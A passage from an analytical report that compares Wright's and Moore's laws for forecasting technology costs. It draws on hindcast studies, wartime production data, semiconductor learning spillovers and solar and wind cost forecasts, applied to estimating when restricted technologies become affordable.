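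If experience drives cost, Wright's law should have its clearest advantage where cumulative production grew most unevenly. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the five most uneven cases were laser diodes, wind turbines, magnesium, titanium sponge (the porous raw form of the metal) and polystyrene. For titanium sponge, the yearly changes that Wright's law left unexplained had a standard deviation of 0.075, compared with 0.099 for Moore's law. The two laws fitted magnesium almost equally well, and Moore's law fitted the other three better. These are fits to past data rather than forecasts, and five products are too few to settle the question, but they show no general advantage for Wright's law.

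### Why one study found experience curves far superior

An earlier set of hindcasts strongly favoured Wright's law. Alberth's *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (2007; journal version 2008) tested experience curves on 12 technologies, including Ford's Model T, memory chips, gas turbines and Brazilian ethanol. Lafond and colleagues report that the study found experience curves "vastly superior" to a trend over time.

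In the working paper, Alberth fitted a line to the first two points in a record, forecast the cost after one to six more doublings of cumulative production, then added the next point and repeated the process. The logarithmic errors centred on zero and were fairly symmetrical, even for forecasts three doublings ahead, which usually meant 6 to 12 years. Only four technologies had records long enough to test forecasts six doublings ahead.

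The most important difference from the later studies is that Alberth measured the forecast horizon in doublings of cumulative production. Alberth tested forecasts of what a product would cost once factories had made eight times as many, without predicting when that would happen. Lafond and colleagues tested forecasts of the cost in a given year, which is closer to what someone planning a restriction needs to know.

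The samples also differed. Alberth chose technologies that were still growing and, with one exception, had at least three doublings to forecast. All of them had therefore had some success, as Alberth acknowledged. Memory chips had more than 20 doublings and laser diodes had 13, so many of the long-range forecasts came from these two. Alberth pooled the raw errors, whereas Lafond and colleagues first scaled them by how erratic each technology's costs had been. In a set of 12, a few products whose production growth slowed markedly could also give Wright's law a large advantage over a time trend.

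Lafond and colleagues assumed constant growth to estimate missing early production. This makes cumulative production look smoother, which may favour a tie between the two laws. They tried slightly different methods and found little change in the overall results. Nagy and colleagues simply summed annual production and also found the laws nearly equal, so the correction is unlikely to explain the whole difference from Alberth's results. For predicting when a technology will become cheap, the larger studies deserve more weight because they cover four or five times as many technologies as Alberth's and measure in years how far ahead they forecast.

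### Wright's law had the true production figures

In all these tests, the Wright's law hindcasts used production figures that no forecaster would have had. For example, a hindcast from 1980 of the cost in 1995 used actual factory output over those 15 years, while the Moore's law hindcast used only data up to 1980. This is a fair way to test the link between production and cost, but it does not show how well Wright's law predicts a date if the forecaster must also predict production.

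The missing error, from forecasting production wrongly, can be large. If a forecaster expects the cumulative production of solar panels to keep growing at its historical logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, but it grows at 0.218, the price after 19 years will be about twice the forecast, even if the exponent of 0.38 is exactly right. That error is nearly as large as the standard deviation from price shocks and an uncertain trend combined. Alberth cites a 2004 review by Schaeffer, which found that early experience-curve projections for solar power did poorly, partly because forecasters had assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue.

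True production figures may also contain information about the costs being forecast. People usually buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper, so high production in 1995 is partly a result of low costs by 1995. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this problem but set it aside. A slight win for Wright's law when it is given the true production figures is therefore only weak evidence that it forecasts better than Moore's law.

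The advantage was probably modest in these records, because production mostly grew so steadily that extrapolating it would often have been nearly accurate. A restriction is likely to disturb that growth, and the production forecast could then become the largest source of error. The planner may even have to predict how well the restriction will be enforced before predicting how long it will last.

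### How far the sample resembles restricted goods

The three studies that found the laws nearly equal, or tested Moore's law alone, are not independent. Farmer is an author of each, and all three rely mainly on the Performance Curve Database, which Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. The studies' agreement shows that different statistical methods give similar results on much the same data, but it is weaker evidence that another collection of technologies would behave the same way.

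Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are classed as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of these records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop before the oil shocks of the 1970s. The firm had popularised the experience curve and had little reason to print examples that did not fit. Lafond and colleagues warn that the database as a whole probably has a strong sample bias, because it consists of experience curves from the published literature.

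Farmer and Lafond added another kind of selection by removing 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. They chose these using the complete records, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power. The error ranges therefore apply only to technologies that will go on to improve, and a planner has to allow separately for the chance that a restricted technology will not. Ignoring that chance makes the forecast date too early, which is usually safer than making it too late.

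The tests often use prices in place of costs. Farmer and Lafond say that only a few of their records are prices, but Lafond and colleagues, whose sample is nearly the same, say that unit costs are often unavailable. Sellers' pricing can cause breaks in a price record that don't reflect changes in the technology, though this matters less when the excluded actor would be a buyer. The price of a television set also understates the technology's progress, because sets improved greatly over the years. Farmer and Lafond think that better data would make the forecasts more accurate.

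Nobody chose these technologies to represent restricted goods. Transistors, memory chips and DNA sequencing come closest, and DNA sequencing had to be left out of the test of Wright's law. The data requirements would also exclude many of the technologies a planner most wants to know about. Nagy and colleagues required ten unbroken years of production data, and Lafond and colleagues kept only products whose production had grown. A product that a government had successfully suppressed, or that a few secretive laboratories made in small batches, would have met neither condition. The hindcasts are good evidence about ordinary commercial goods in growing markets. They apply best when the restricted technology uses parts from such a market, and much less well when the restriction would disrupt the technology's whole production.

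### Forecasts by experts

A planner might reasonably ask specialists instead of using either law. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert elicitations with four statistical methods for six energy technologies. Expert elicitations are structured surveys in which specialists give a range of costs they expect. The statistical methods use either deployment, as in Wright's law, or time, as in Moore's. The team compared forecasts starting from past years with actual costs in 2019.

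The statistical forecasts' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were generally too narrow. The statistical models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre linked to one of the authors. But the comparison covered ten years at most, and the technologies all belonged to one sector in a period of strong policy support. The team cautions against concluding that models beat experts in general.

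Both approaches also predicted too little progress for five of the six technologies. Quartz reported in 2021 that Gambhir had found the same for offshore wind, whose cost fell much faster than any of the 2014 forecasts in the comparison. This kind of error is dangerous for a restriction because the restricted technology becomes cheap sooner than forecast.

Experts have also made the opposite mistake. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Expert opinion therefore has no constant bias that a planner could subtract. It is more useful to widen any range that experts give, especially at the early end if early failure would do serious harm.

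For a technology with no price record, there may be nothing to extrapolate, and it is then hard to avoid relying on experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to ask them an easier question. Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, then converted the ratings into likely learning rates using evidence from other technologies. In a check against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is a small test on familiar technologies, and it is hard to judge the complexity of a solar panel without being influenced by how cheap panels have become. Still, a planner could ask similar questions about a new laboratory instrument long before it has a price series.

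### Tests since 2025

Recent work has not changed the ranking. Baumgärtner and Farmer, writing in November 2026, call for better out-of-sample tests and say that the best forecasting method "remains an open question". Their own hindcasts cover only national differences in installation and other project costs for solar and wind. They fitted a model to five-year windows of these costs, then forecast how far each country would be from the world average. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and outcome was about 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. They did not test the global trends on these data because a test on two short series would have been meaningless. For those trends, they relied on earlier studies of many technologies.

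Their paper does offer some support for Farmer and Lafond's error ranges. Later renewable costs have so far typically stayed within the 95% range. This is better evidence than another test on past prices because nobody knew these costs when the forecasts were made, though it comes from the same few energy technologies.

The hindcasts compared formulas, but not different ways of counting production for the same product, so they give a planner little help in deciding whose production to count. That choice made a large difference to the electrolyser forecasts of Atouife and Jenkins.

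More tests on the same kind of data are unlikely to distinguish between the two laws. Nagy and colleagues pointed out that this would require enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database had too few. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar and wind to become such cases as their deployment slows, but a planner who needs a forecast now has to look for other evidence on whether production itself lowers cost.

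## Whether production itself causes costs to fall

A ban that shrinks production will delay the affordability date only if production itself lowers cost. A close fit between production and cost doesn't establish this, because by Sahal's identity any two steady trends would produce one, even if neither affected the other. There may also be reverse causality, where something unrelated to production makes the product cheaper and people buy more of it because the price is lower.

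In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy gives an invented example of reverse causality. An industry's costs fall by 20% every two years, however much it produces. Each drop in price doubles demand, so cumulative output also doubles every two years. Plotting cost against cumulative output would show a learning rate of 20%, although experience has no effect on cost. A ban that halved this industry's sales would not delay the fall in cost.

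### How a learning curve can appear without learning

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned of this problem in the models that economists use for energy and climate policy. Lafond and colleagues set out Nordhaus's argument in their study of wartime production. It starts from the two-variable formula that did badly in the hindcasts:

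c = c(0) · Q^(−β) · e^(−αt)

Here β is the true effect of experience, and α is the rate at which log cost would fall even if cumulative production stood still. A second equation describes yearly sales, q:

q = q(0) · c^(−ε) · e^(dt)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price, and d is the rate at which demand would grow at a constant price. If production grows exponentially, yearly and cumulative output grow at the same rate r, and the two equations become

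μ = α + βr and r = εμ + d

The fitted Wright exponent is μ/r, as before, and solving the equations gives

ω = (α + βd) / (αε + d)

The fitted exponent ω therefore depends on demand as well as learning, and it equals β only when α is zero. If α is positive, ω is larger than β in this model, provided βε is below one (otherwise falling prices and rising sales would reinforce each other without limit). Treating ω as β then makes a restriction on production look more effective than it is.

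Solar panels, with a μ of 0.121 and an r of 0.318, are an example of how hard it is to tell from the usual data whether production causes costs to fall. If the elasticity of demand is 1, demand would have grown at 0.197 a year without any change in price. An α of 0.121 and a β of zero would then mean that panels became cheaper only because of changes that happened over time, regardless of production. An α of zero and a β of 0.38 would mean that production caused the whole decline. Both versions, and every mixture in between, reproduce the two growth rates exactly.

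Even in a market where buyers ignore price (ε = 0), the fitted exponent is β + α/d, which still includes the effect of time. The effects of production and time can be separated only if production also grows unevenly.

Even when production grows unevenly, the data can mislead if buyers respond to price. Thompson (2012) simulated costs that depended only on time and on random shocks that faded slowly, with buyers who bought more when prices fell. According to Lafond and colleagues, ordinary experience-curve regressions found an effect of production in these simulations, though there was none. This might happen because a random run of low costs raises sales, so cumulative production grows unusually fast while costs are low. The errors in real experience curves are typically persistent too.

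Adding a time trend does not solve the problem because it makes the estimates unstable. In Nordhaus's own work with real data, including time in the equation sometimes changed the estimated effect of experience more than tenfold. Papineau found in 2006 that a time trend greatly reduced the apparent effect of experience on renewable energy costs. In a car factory that Levitt, List and Syverson studied, estimates from weekly data gave time and experience opposite effects on defects, but estimates from the larger set of daily data did not. More observations help, but a better test needs production that rises and falls for reasons other than price.

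### American production in the Second World War

Lafond and colleagues found such a case in the United States between 1940 and 1945. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold from 1940 to 1942, and the country eventually made about two-thirds of the military equipment of both sides combined. Military needs determined the orders, and in 1943 a War Department review board wrote that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Price was among the official criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but not among the three that replaced them in March 1942, which were speed of delivery, keeping the best factories free for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

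Price still had some influence. The government may have favoured the cheaper of two similar planes, and an efficient firm could hope for repeat orders. But most manufacturers were working near full capacity, and the army could not replace tanks with bombers just because bombers had become cheaper.

Production also rose and fell unusually sharply. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month that September, and had cut output drastically by the following spring. The labour needed for each vehicle kept falling more or less steadily. Either experience or the passage of time could explain this, but economies of scale cannot, because output was shrinking.

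To separate those two causes, Lafond and colleagues related each month's change in log cost to that month's change in the log of cumulative production. The slope of the fitted line measures the effect of experience. The intercept measures the time trend, which is how much cost would fall in a month when experience did not grow.

They used three data sets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, of which 124 are for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products. Greenwald, one of the team, found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. Because each product has only two costs, the estimates rely on differences between products in the growth of cumulative production and the time between the two dates. The third contains price indices for the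 contracts of War Department branches, such as the Army Air Forces.

The table gives their main estimates, with the exponents converted to learning rates.

| Data | Average fall per month | Learning rate, experience alone | Learning rate, with time trend | Share of decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

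Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. They kept this conclusion in the version they published in 2022. Once they had allowed for experience and time, the current month's output made almost no difference to costs.

The unit-cost and contract-price data matter more than the labour-hour data for estimating when an excluded actor could afford the technology, because that actor must also pay for materials and machinery. Time accounts for more than half of the decline in both the cost and price data. The labour data come mostly from aircraft, which were improving quickly, and extra machinery may have reduced labour hours more than it reduced total cost. Thompson collected better figures on machinery in the yards that built Liberty cargo ships and found in 2001 that earlier work had largely overestimated learning there.

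The figure of half is rough. In the contract data, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant once the equation included time, and it disappeared when each branch had its own time trend, although the margins of error were wide. The government also used Wright's law to negotiate prices, at least for aircraft, so some contract prices may have followed the law partly because officials expected them to. The labour estimates were much more consistent across methods.

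Prewar production was another source of uncertainty, because the team had to estimate it for the unit-cost and contract data. American factories had built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the team assumed that earlier experience with every model equaled a fifth of its wartime output. For the P-61 fighter, with 680 built during the war, the team added 136 earlier planes that never existed, to represent experience with other models. Under other assumptions, time often accounted for more of the fall in costs, but raising its share above about 70% required implausible assumptions.

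Results differed widely between products. The price index for the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing, rose during the war, so the team left it out of the combined estimate. For medical and chemical supplies, the estimated effect of experience changed sign when the equation included time. In a 1945 study of shipbuilding, Searle found that the rate at which costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard. A planner who knows the average learning rate for a technology may therefore still misjudge how fast costs will fall at a particular factory.

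The wartime results also apply best to fixed designs. Factories made thousands of copies of the same tank or plane, whereas many restricted technologies go through several generations. Research could also have lowered costs, in which case both estimates are probably too high. It grew quickly during the war, and the team had no monthly figures for it. The team thinks this problem is limited because military research mostly aimed to make weapons better rather than cheaper.

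Despite these doubts, the study is the best evidence here that production is one cause of falling costs, but not the only one. If the passage of time accounts for between a third and 60% of the fall, as in the table, halving the growth of cumulative production would lengthen the 19-year wait for solar panels to between 24 and 29 years.

### When Boeing cut its output

Mishina studied Boeing's Seattle plant, one of the factories that made those wartime planes, and reached a different conclusion. The plant delivered 362 B-17 bombers in March 1944, its highest monthly total, and began converting to the larger B-29 in April. Labour per airframe reached its low in August, then rose by 39% to 21,357 hours by December, when the plant delivered 100 planes. Wright's law cannot explain this increase, because cumulative production never falls.

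The usual learning curve seemed to fit the B-17 data very well, with a learning rate of 28%, but its errors followed a pattern, which suggested that something was missing. Mishina compared three measures of experience: time since production began, cumulative output, and the plant's highest monthly output to date. The equations also allowed for current output and the amount of machinery per hour of labour. Highest monthly output explained the data best, and once the equation included it, cumulative output had almost no further effect.

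This result fits what happened inside the factory. Boeing had equipped it to make 75 planes a month, and it eventually made almost five times as many without further investment in capacity. Individual workers' skill is unlikely to explain the improvement. Many experienced craftsmen had left for the armed forces or become supervisors, while the number of women at the plant rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. Most of these women had been in factory jobs for only a year or two when the plant was at its most efficient. Changes to the plane don't explain the improvement either, because they mostly added weapons and made it harder to build.

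Mishina credits the managers who reorganised the work. They divided each plane into more subassemblies so more people could work on it at once, improved control of parts from suppliers, and reduced the errors that forced workers to refit parts by hand. The average time a plane spent in the building fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944. The managers had to find these improvements because the plant had run out of floor space and the government wanted more planes.

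If Mishina is right, a factory becomes more efficient when it has to produce more than ever before. A limit that kept output at or below its previous peak would stop this progress. Wright's law, by contrast, predicts that costs would keep falling, though ever more slowly, because cumulative production would still be growing.

Planning on this result would be a mistake, however, because it comes from the labour hours of a single plant. Mishina acknowledges that the confusion of converting to the B-29 may have hidden continued learning. Labour per plane also fell for five months after output peaked, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which learning ends at the peak. Lafond and colleagues found that the result did not hold across their much larger set of products, and Ford's armoured car is a clear exception.

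### Progress before anyone sells the product

Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 technologies that depended on advances in science and improved rapidly with little or no commercial production. Lafond and colleagues take this as evidence that production experience is not the main cause of progress at this stage, and perhaps not later either.

New materials accounted for most of the rapid progress in organic transistors, in solar cells and displays that use tiny crystals called quantum dots, and in quantum computers, according to Funk's *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Most of the progress in a new type of memory chip and in superconducting circuits came from making parts smaller. Scientific research helped engineers find the materials and understand what would change as the parts shrank. These improvements did not require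 earlier production in large volumes.

These cases show that technologies can improve without commercial production, though production might still have helped. Because they all improved rapidly, they do not show how often a technology that isn't sold fails to improve. An improved laboratory device may also remain far too expensive for most buyers. Funk examined 143 start-ups valued at more than a billion dollars, and none was based on quantum dots, superconductors or quantum computers.

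Restricting sales would do little to slow a technology at this stage, since there are hardly any sales to prevent. The planner would do better to watch published research and laboratory results, and to expect that the technology may improve a lot before the first product appears.

### Production as a sign of research

A product's output may indicate how much research its manufacturer is willing to fund. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen examined this possibility in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (2000), using detailed cost and research records for 221 specialty chemicals from one large company. The link between cost and experience was strongest for chemicals whose production the company had specifically tried to improve, especially through research into better ways of making them. Experience in making the chemicals did not generally prompt or inform that research.

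Cumulative production predicted cost because the company had more reason to study the chemicals it already made a lot of. A saving of one dollar per kilogram is worth more on a chemical that will sell in large quantities, and past output is a guide to future output. The research lowered the costs of these chemicals, which produced a learning curve.

Evidence from chip factories supports the same conclusion. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yield, the share of chips that function, rather than to production volume itself. Some of what engineers learn is specific to the place where they develop a process, so they lose that knowledge when they move the process elsewhere.

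For some restrictions this distinction makes little difference. If a ban removes most of a product's future customers, its manufacturer has less reason to pay for research, and progress slows much as Wright's law would predict. The law fails when somebody pays for research without expecting to sell much. A government that wants a weapon, or a replacement for an import it can no longer buy, may spend heavily on a product made in tiny numbers. The product's cost could then fall much faster than Wright's law would predict from its output. Export limits can encourage such spending, because they leave domestic manufacturers with customers who cannot buy elsewhere. A planner should therefore track the target's research budget and engineers as well as the number of units it makes.

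### Learning from foreign chipmakers

How much a country learns from its own production also depends on what it can learn from others. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured this for DRAM memory chips, using quarterly shipments for 32 companies and seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992.

They had no data on the companies' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model of competition, a company with a larger market share charges a larger margin over cost. They assumed that a 1% fall in price raised demand by 1.8%, so a company with 18% of the market had a cost 10% below the price. This cost is net of the future savings the company expects from making another chip now. They then estimated how much each company's cost depended on its own cumulative output, that of other companies in its country, and that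 of companies abroad.

The learning rate averaged about 20%. A chip made by another company added about 0.3 times as much to a company's experience as a chip of its own, with no clear difference between foreign and domestic companies. Because the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company, most of a typical company's experience came from others. Japanese companies did not learn faster than their rivals, although many American commentators at the time thought they did.

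As with other experience curves, it is difficult to separate the effect of production from the effect of time in these estimates. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate changed little, but the rate for one generation dropped from 18% to 1% and the rate for the next rose from 19% to 32%. The estimates of how much companies learned from one another were more stable.

Experience making one generation of chips helped much with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven companies that had not made the previous generation entered the market for 64K chips, and five established companies left. A country kept out of one generation by a restriction may therefore be less disadvantaged in the next than its production record suggests.

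The study also covers a real limit on output, a 1986 trade agreement with the United States under which the Japanese government encouraged its chipmakers to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that, for two generations of chips, this had roughly the same effect as a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs. That was in addition to any effect on learning, so a limit on production can make a product more expensive for buyers well before it slows technical progress.

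There is also more recent evidence that knowledge crosses borders, but under conditions that a government may be able to change. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) used industry data from 2004 to 2019 to estimate a learning rate of around 22%. The effect of experience appeared much smaller when they ignored learning from other countries. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, they found that factories also learn across different chip technologies, which would make it harder for a latecomer to skip a generation.

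Goldberg and colleagues think much of this knowledge spreads by the routes already described, such as foreign investment and licences, and through customers who order from factories in several countries. Companies do most of these things voluntarily and can stop. The team found no country other than the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think restricted access to that technology is one reason China has struggled to reach the frontier despite policies similar to those of its Asian neighbours.

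Suppose a country's only chipmaker has made 10 million of the world's 100 million chips of a certain kind. If it learns 30% as much from each foreign chip as from one of its own, its experience is equivalent to making 37 million chips (10 million + 0.3 × 90 million). If everyone's cumulative output doubles, so does the chipmaker's experience, and at a learning rate of 20% its cost per chip falls by 20%.

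If a restriction cuts the chipmaker's new output by four-fifths but leaves it free to learn from others, its cost still falls by 17%. If it produces as much as planned but learns nothing new from abroad, its cost falls by only 7%. With both restrictions, its cost falls by about 2%. Limiting output alone therefore does little to slow the fall in cost for a small producer with good access to foreign knowledge. Limiting output would matter more for a country that already makes most of the world's supply, since it has less to learn from others.

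The calculation assumes that a factory running at a fifth of its planned output can make full use of what others learn, which may be too generous. It also assumes that a government could completely stop knowledge from spreading, although published papers and engineers carry some of it. Both assumptions exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of restriction, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse it.

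## Solar and wind power: forecasts checked against later prices

Some published forecasts of solar and wind costs were for years that have now passed, so they allow a fairer test than a hindcast.

In 2013 Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and costs from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges show the typical size of an error and are not confidence limits, so a result somewhat outside them would not be very surprising.

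The closest figures for comparison are American. The Department of Energy's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017) put the cost of home solar at 16 cents in 2017. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems* (2021) reports that by early 2020 home systems were 93% of the way to a government target of 10 cents. Their electricity therefore still cost more than 10 cents, at least two-thirds above the forecast and near or beyond the top of its range. At the rate of decline that the forecast implied for the 2020s, about 10% a year, home solar was more than four years behind the forecast.

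The forecast of 6 cents in 2020 was for home systems. Nagy and colleagues expected large systems to cost about two-thirds as much, or 4 cents, so the forecast did not come true three years early when large solar farms reached 6 cents in 2017. The gap between home and large systems turned out much wider than they expected. In the decade to 2020, according to NREL, the price of solar modules fell by 85% and the cost of a complete solar farm by 82%, but a complete home system fell by only 64%. Labour, grid connection, overheads and profit make up much of the cost of a home system, and these did not fall as fast as the price of the panels. High American costs may also explain part of the miss, since Atouife and Jenkins note that such costs are much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

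The forecast also started too low. Expensive materials had recently pushed solar costs above their long-term trend. Nagy and colleagues forecast from the trend line, so their projection dropped sharply in its first year. Industry experts thought the high prices were temporary, and they were right about modules. A forecast that started from the latest cost would have been higher, and probably closer to what home systems cost in 2020.

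### Scenarios built on old prices

Climate researchers often take future energy costs from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that these models used to substantially overestimate the cost of renewables. To check more recent ones, they took about 570 scenarios from 13 models in the database for the United Nations climate panel's 2022 report. For each scenario, they forecast investment costs in 2040 themselves, using the amount of solar or wind power the scenario assumed. The scenario's solar cost was higher than their median forecast in 85% of cases. For wind, the scenarios roughly agreed with their forecasts.

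The cost of solar power in 2040 is still unknown, so this only compares one forecast with another. The scenarios' costs for 2020 can be checked against actual costs, and almost all were too high. Many of these were short-range projections, from scenarios that dated from before 2020. When Baumgärtner and Farmer rescaled each scenario to start from the true 2020 cost, only 25% of the solar costs remained above their median forecast. Most of the disagreement therefore came from outdated starting costs rather than the rate at which the models reduced them.

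A planner can easily make the same mistake with a restricted technology, whose current price may be secret. Someone who treats a five-year-old price as today's will predict affordability five years too late, even with the right rate of decline. The spread of the scenarios would also have given little warning of an early date, since no model had solar costs below the 15th percentile of Baumgärtner and Farmer's range. Their own forecasts were also too high in all nine countries where they compared them with later solar investment costs, though almost every actual cost was within the 95% range.

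Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, forecast energy costs by extending past trends. Later renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% range of such forecasts, but this is a weak test for forecasts published in 2022. Using the earlier figures for solar modules, the 95% range three years ahead runs from the median divided by 1.7 to the median multiplied by 1.7. If the median forecast were a 30% fall, the range would still include a price rise of almost a fifth.

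### What makes up the cost of solar electricity

Home systems fell behind the forecast because one part of their cost fell more slowly than another. Baumgärtner and Farmer deal with this problem by forecasting each part separately. They collected some 20,000 data points on national costs, covering 65 countries for solar and 68 for onshore wind, and used the standard formula for the average cost of electricity over a plant's lifetime:

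L = (I · C + O) / Y

Here I is the investment per kilowatt of capacity, and C is the share of it that the owner must pay back to lenders and investors each year. O is the yearly cost of operation and maintenance, and Y is the electricity that each kilowatt produces in a year. They divide I into the cost of the solar module or wind turbine and the cost of everything else, such as other equipment, installation and permits.

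The average solar project completed in 2025 cost $667 per kilowatt and ran at 16% of full capacity, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)'s annual cost report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). Each kilowatt therefore produced about 1.4 megawatt-hours a year. On Baumgärtner and Farmer's average figures, the owner pays 8% of the investment each year to investors and 1% for operation. At those rates, the electricity costs 667 × 0.09 / 1.4, or about $43 per megawatt-hour (4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour). IRENA's average is $44.

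If the payment to investors rises from 8% to 9%, the cost of solar electricity rises by 11%, which cancels almost a year of progress at solar's long-run rate. Something similar happened in 2025. The investment cost of solar projects fell by about 6%, but Dardour and colleagues found no change in the cost of solar electricity, because capital had become more expensive and output per kilowatt was slightly lower. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reports that investment costs fell by more than 10% in 2024, while the cost of electricity rose by 0.6% for solar and 3% for onshore wind.

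Neither law predicts interest rates, and Baumgärtner and Farmer assume that the cost of capital stays constant. When a restricted technology needs a large investment, the planner has to consider what the excluded actor would pay to borrow. Dardour and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of capital for renewable projects ranges from around 3% a year in the safest markets to more than 10% in the riskiest. An actor in a risky country could therefore face a much higher total cost than the price of the equipment suggests, unless a government or a rich sponsor supplies the money.

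### Slower growth separates the two laws

The cost of solar modules and the other investment costs of solar power have each fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. If these trends continue, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar power will cost $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law gives $12 to $15 with the slower deployment in scenarios from Way, Ives and colleagues. Baumgärtner and Farmer describe the $8 as a Moore's law forecast, but they calculate it from experience curves (Wright's law), assuming that solar deployment keeps growing by 30% a year. The two laws agree when deployment grows at a steady rate, a result known as Sahal's identity. For wind, the choice of law makes little difference to the forecast.

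The gap between the two laws' forecasts depends on how sharply deployment slows. According to Dardour and colleagues, the world added 511 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, bringing the total to 2,392. The total grew by 27%, which was below the long-run average. If the world kept adding 511 gigawatts every year, total capacity in 2050 would be about 6.3 times as large as in 2025. With the exponent of 0.38 used earlier, Wright's law would predict that module prices roughly halve by then, while Moore's law at the historical rate would predict a fall of 95%. Annual additions are unlikely to stop growing so suddenly, which is why Baumgärtner and Farmer's two forecasts are much closer together.

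Dardour and colleagues project an even earlier slowdown. They use experience curves for each region, adjusted for labour costs, permits and other local conditions. In their projection, the average investment cost of solar falls by about 9% a year until 2030 and then by only 3% a year until 2035, when it is still slightly more than half its 2025 level. If the historical trend of a 12% annual decline continued, the cost would halve in less than six years, at least four years sooner than in their projection. They describe their figures as indicative, not predictive.

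### A floor under the cost of wind power

For wind, splitting costs into parts changes the forecast much more. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but Baumgärtner and Farmer find no lasting decline in the other investment costs over almost three decades. They suggest that the bigger turbines that made wind power cheaper are also harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and installing them has become simpler and more standardised.

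If these trends continue, the total cost of wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. It will be about $43 in 2050, by which time only $8 of it will still be falling. In general, if A is the part of today's cost that is falling at a rate μ and F is the part that is not, the cost after t years is

c(t) = A · e^(−μt) + F

and the shelf life for a budget B is

T = ln(A / (B − F)) / μ

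If B is no larger than F, the technology never becomes affordable. If B is only slightly larger, the wait can be very long, and a small error in F greatly changes the estimated wait.

Working back from the 2050 forecast at 4% a year gives a present cost of about $57, of which $22 is falling. The table compares the waits this calculation gives with those from a single trend of 3% a year, roughly the rate at which wind's total investment cost has fallen.

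| Budget per megawatt-hour | Single trend for the whole cost | Falling part plus floor |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4 years | 10 years |
| $40 | 12 years | 37 years |
| $30 | 21 years | never |

The single trend fits the past well because turbines used to make up more of the cost. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs become a larger share of the total, and the total falls more slowly. For a budget close to the floor, the shelf life depends largely on the component whose cost does not fall, so a planner should look for that component even if it is a small part of the cost today.

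A floor can also be too high. Dardour and colleagues put the average cost of onshore wind in 2025 at $33 in 2025 dollars, below Baumgärtner and Farmer's floor of $35 in 2020 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. The main reason is probably China, which built three-quarters of the new capacity and so dominates IRENA's average. Wind power cost $27 there and averaged $51 in the rest of the world. Baumgärtner and Farmer give every country equal weight when they estimate the costs that do not fall, so their floor describes a typical country rather than the cheapest producer. This matters for a restriction because an excluded actor will look for the cheapest supplier it can reach.

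The evidence for the floor is also indirect. Few sources report wind power's investment costs other than turbines, so Baumgärtner and Farmer subtracted turbine prices from total investment. The result could depend on which year's turbine price they subtracted, because developers usually order turbines a year or two before a wind farm opens. Baumgärtner and Farmer tried delays from zero to three years and found no decline that was significant at the 5% level, but they had data for only six countries before 1999.

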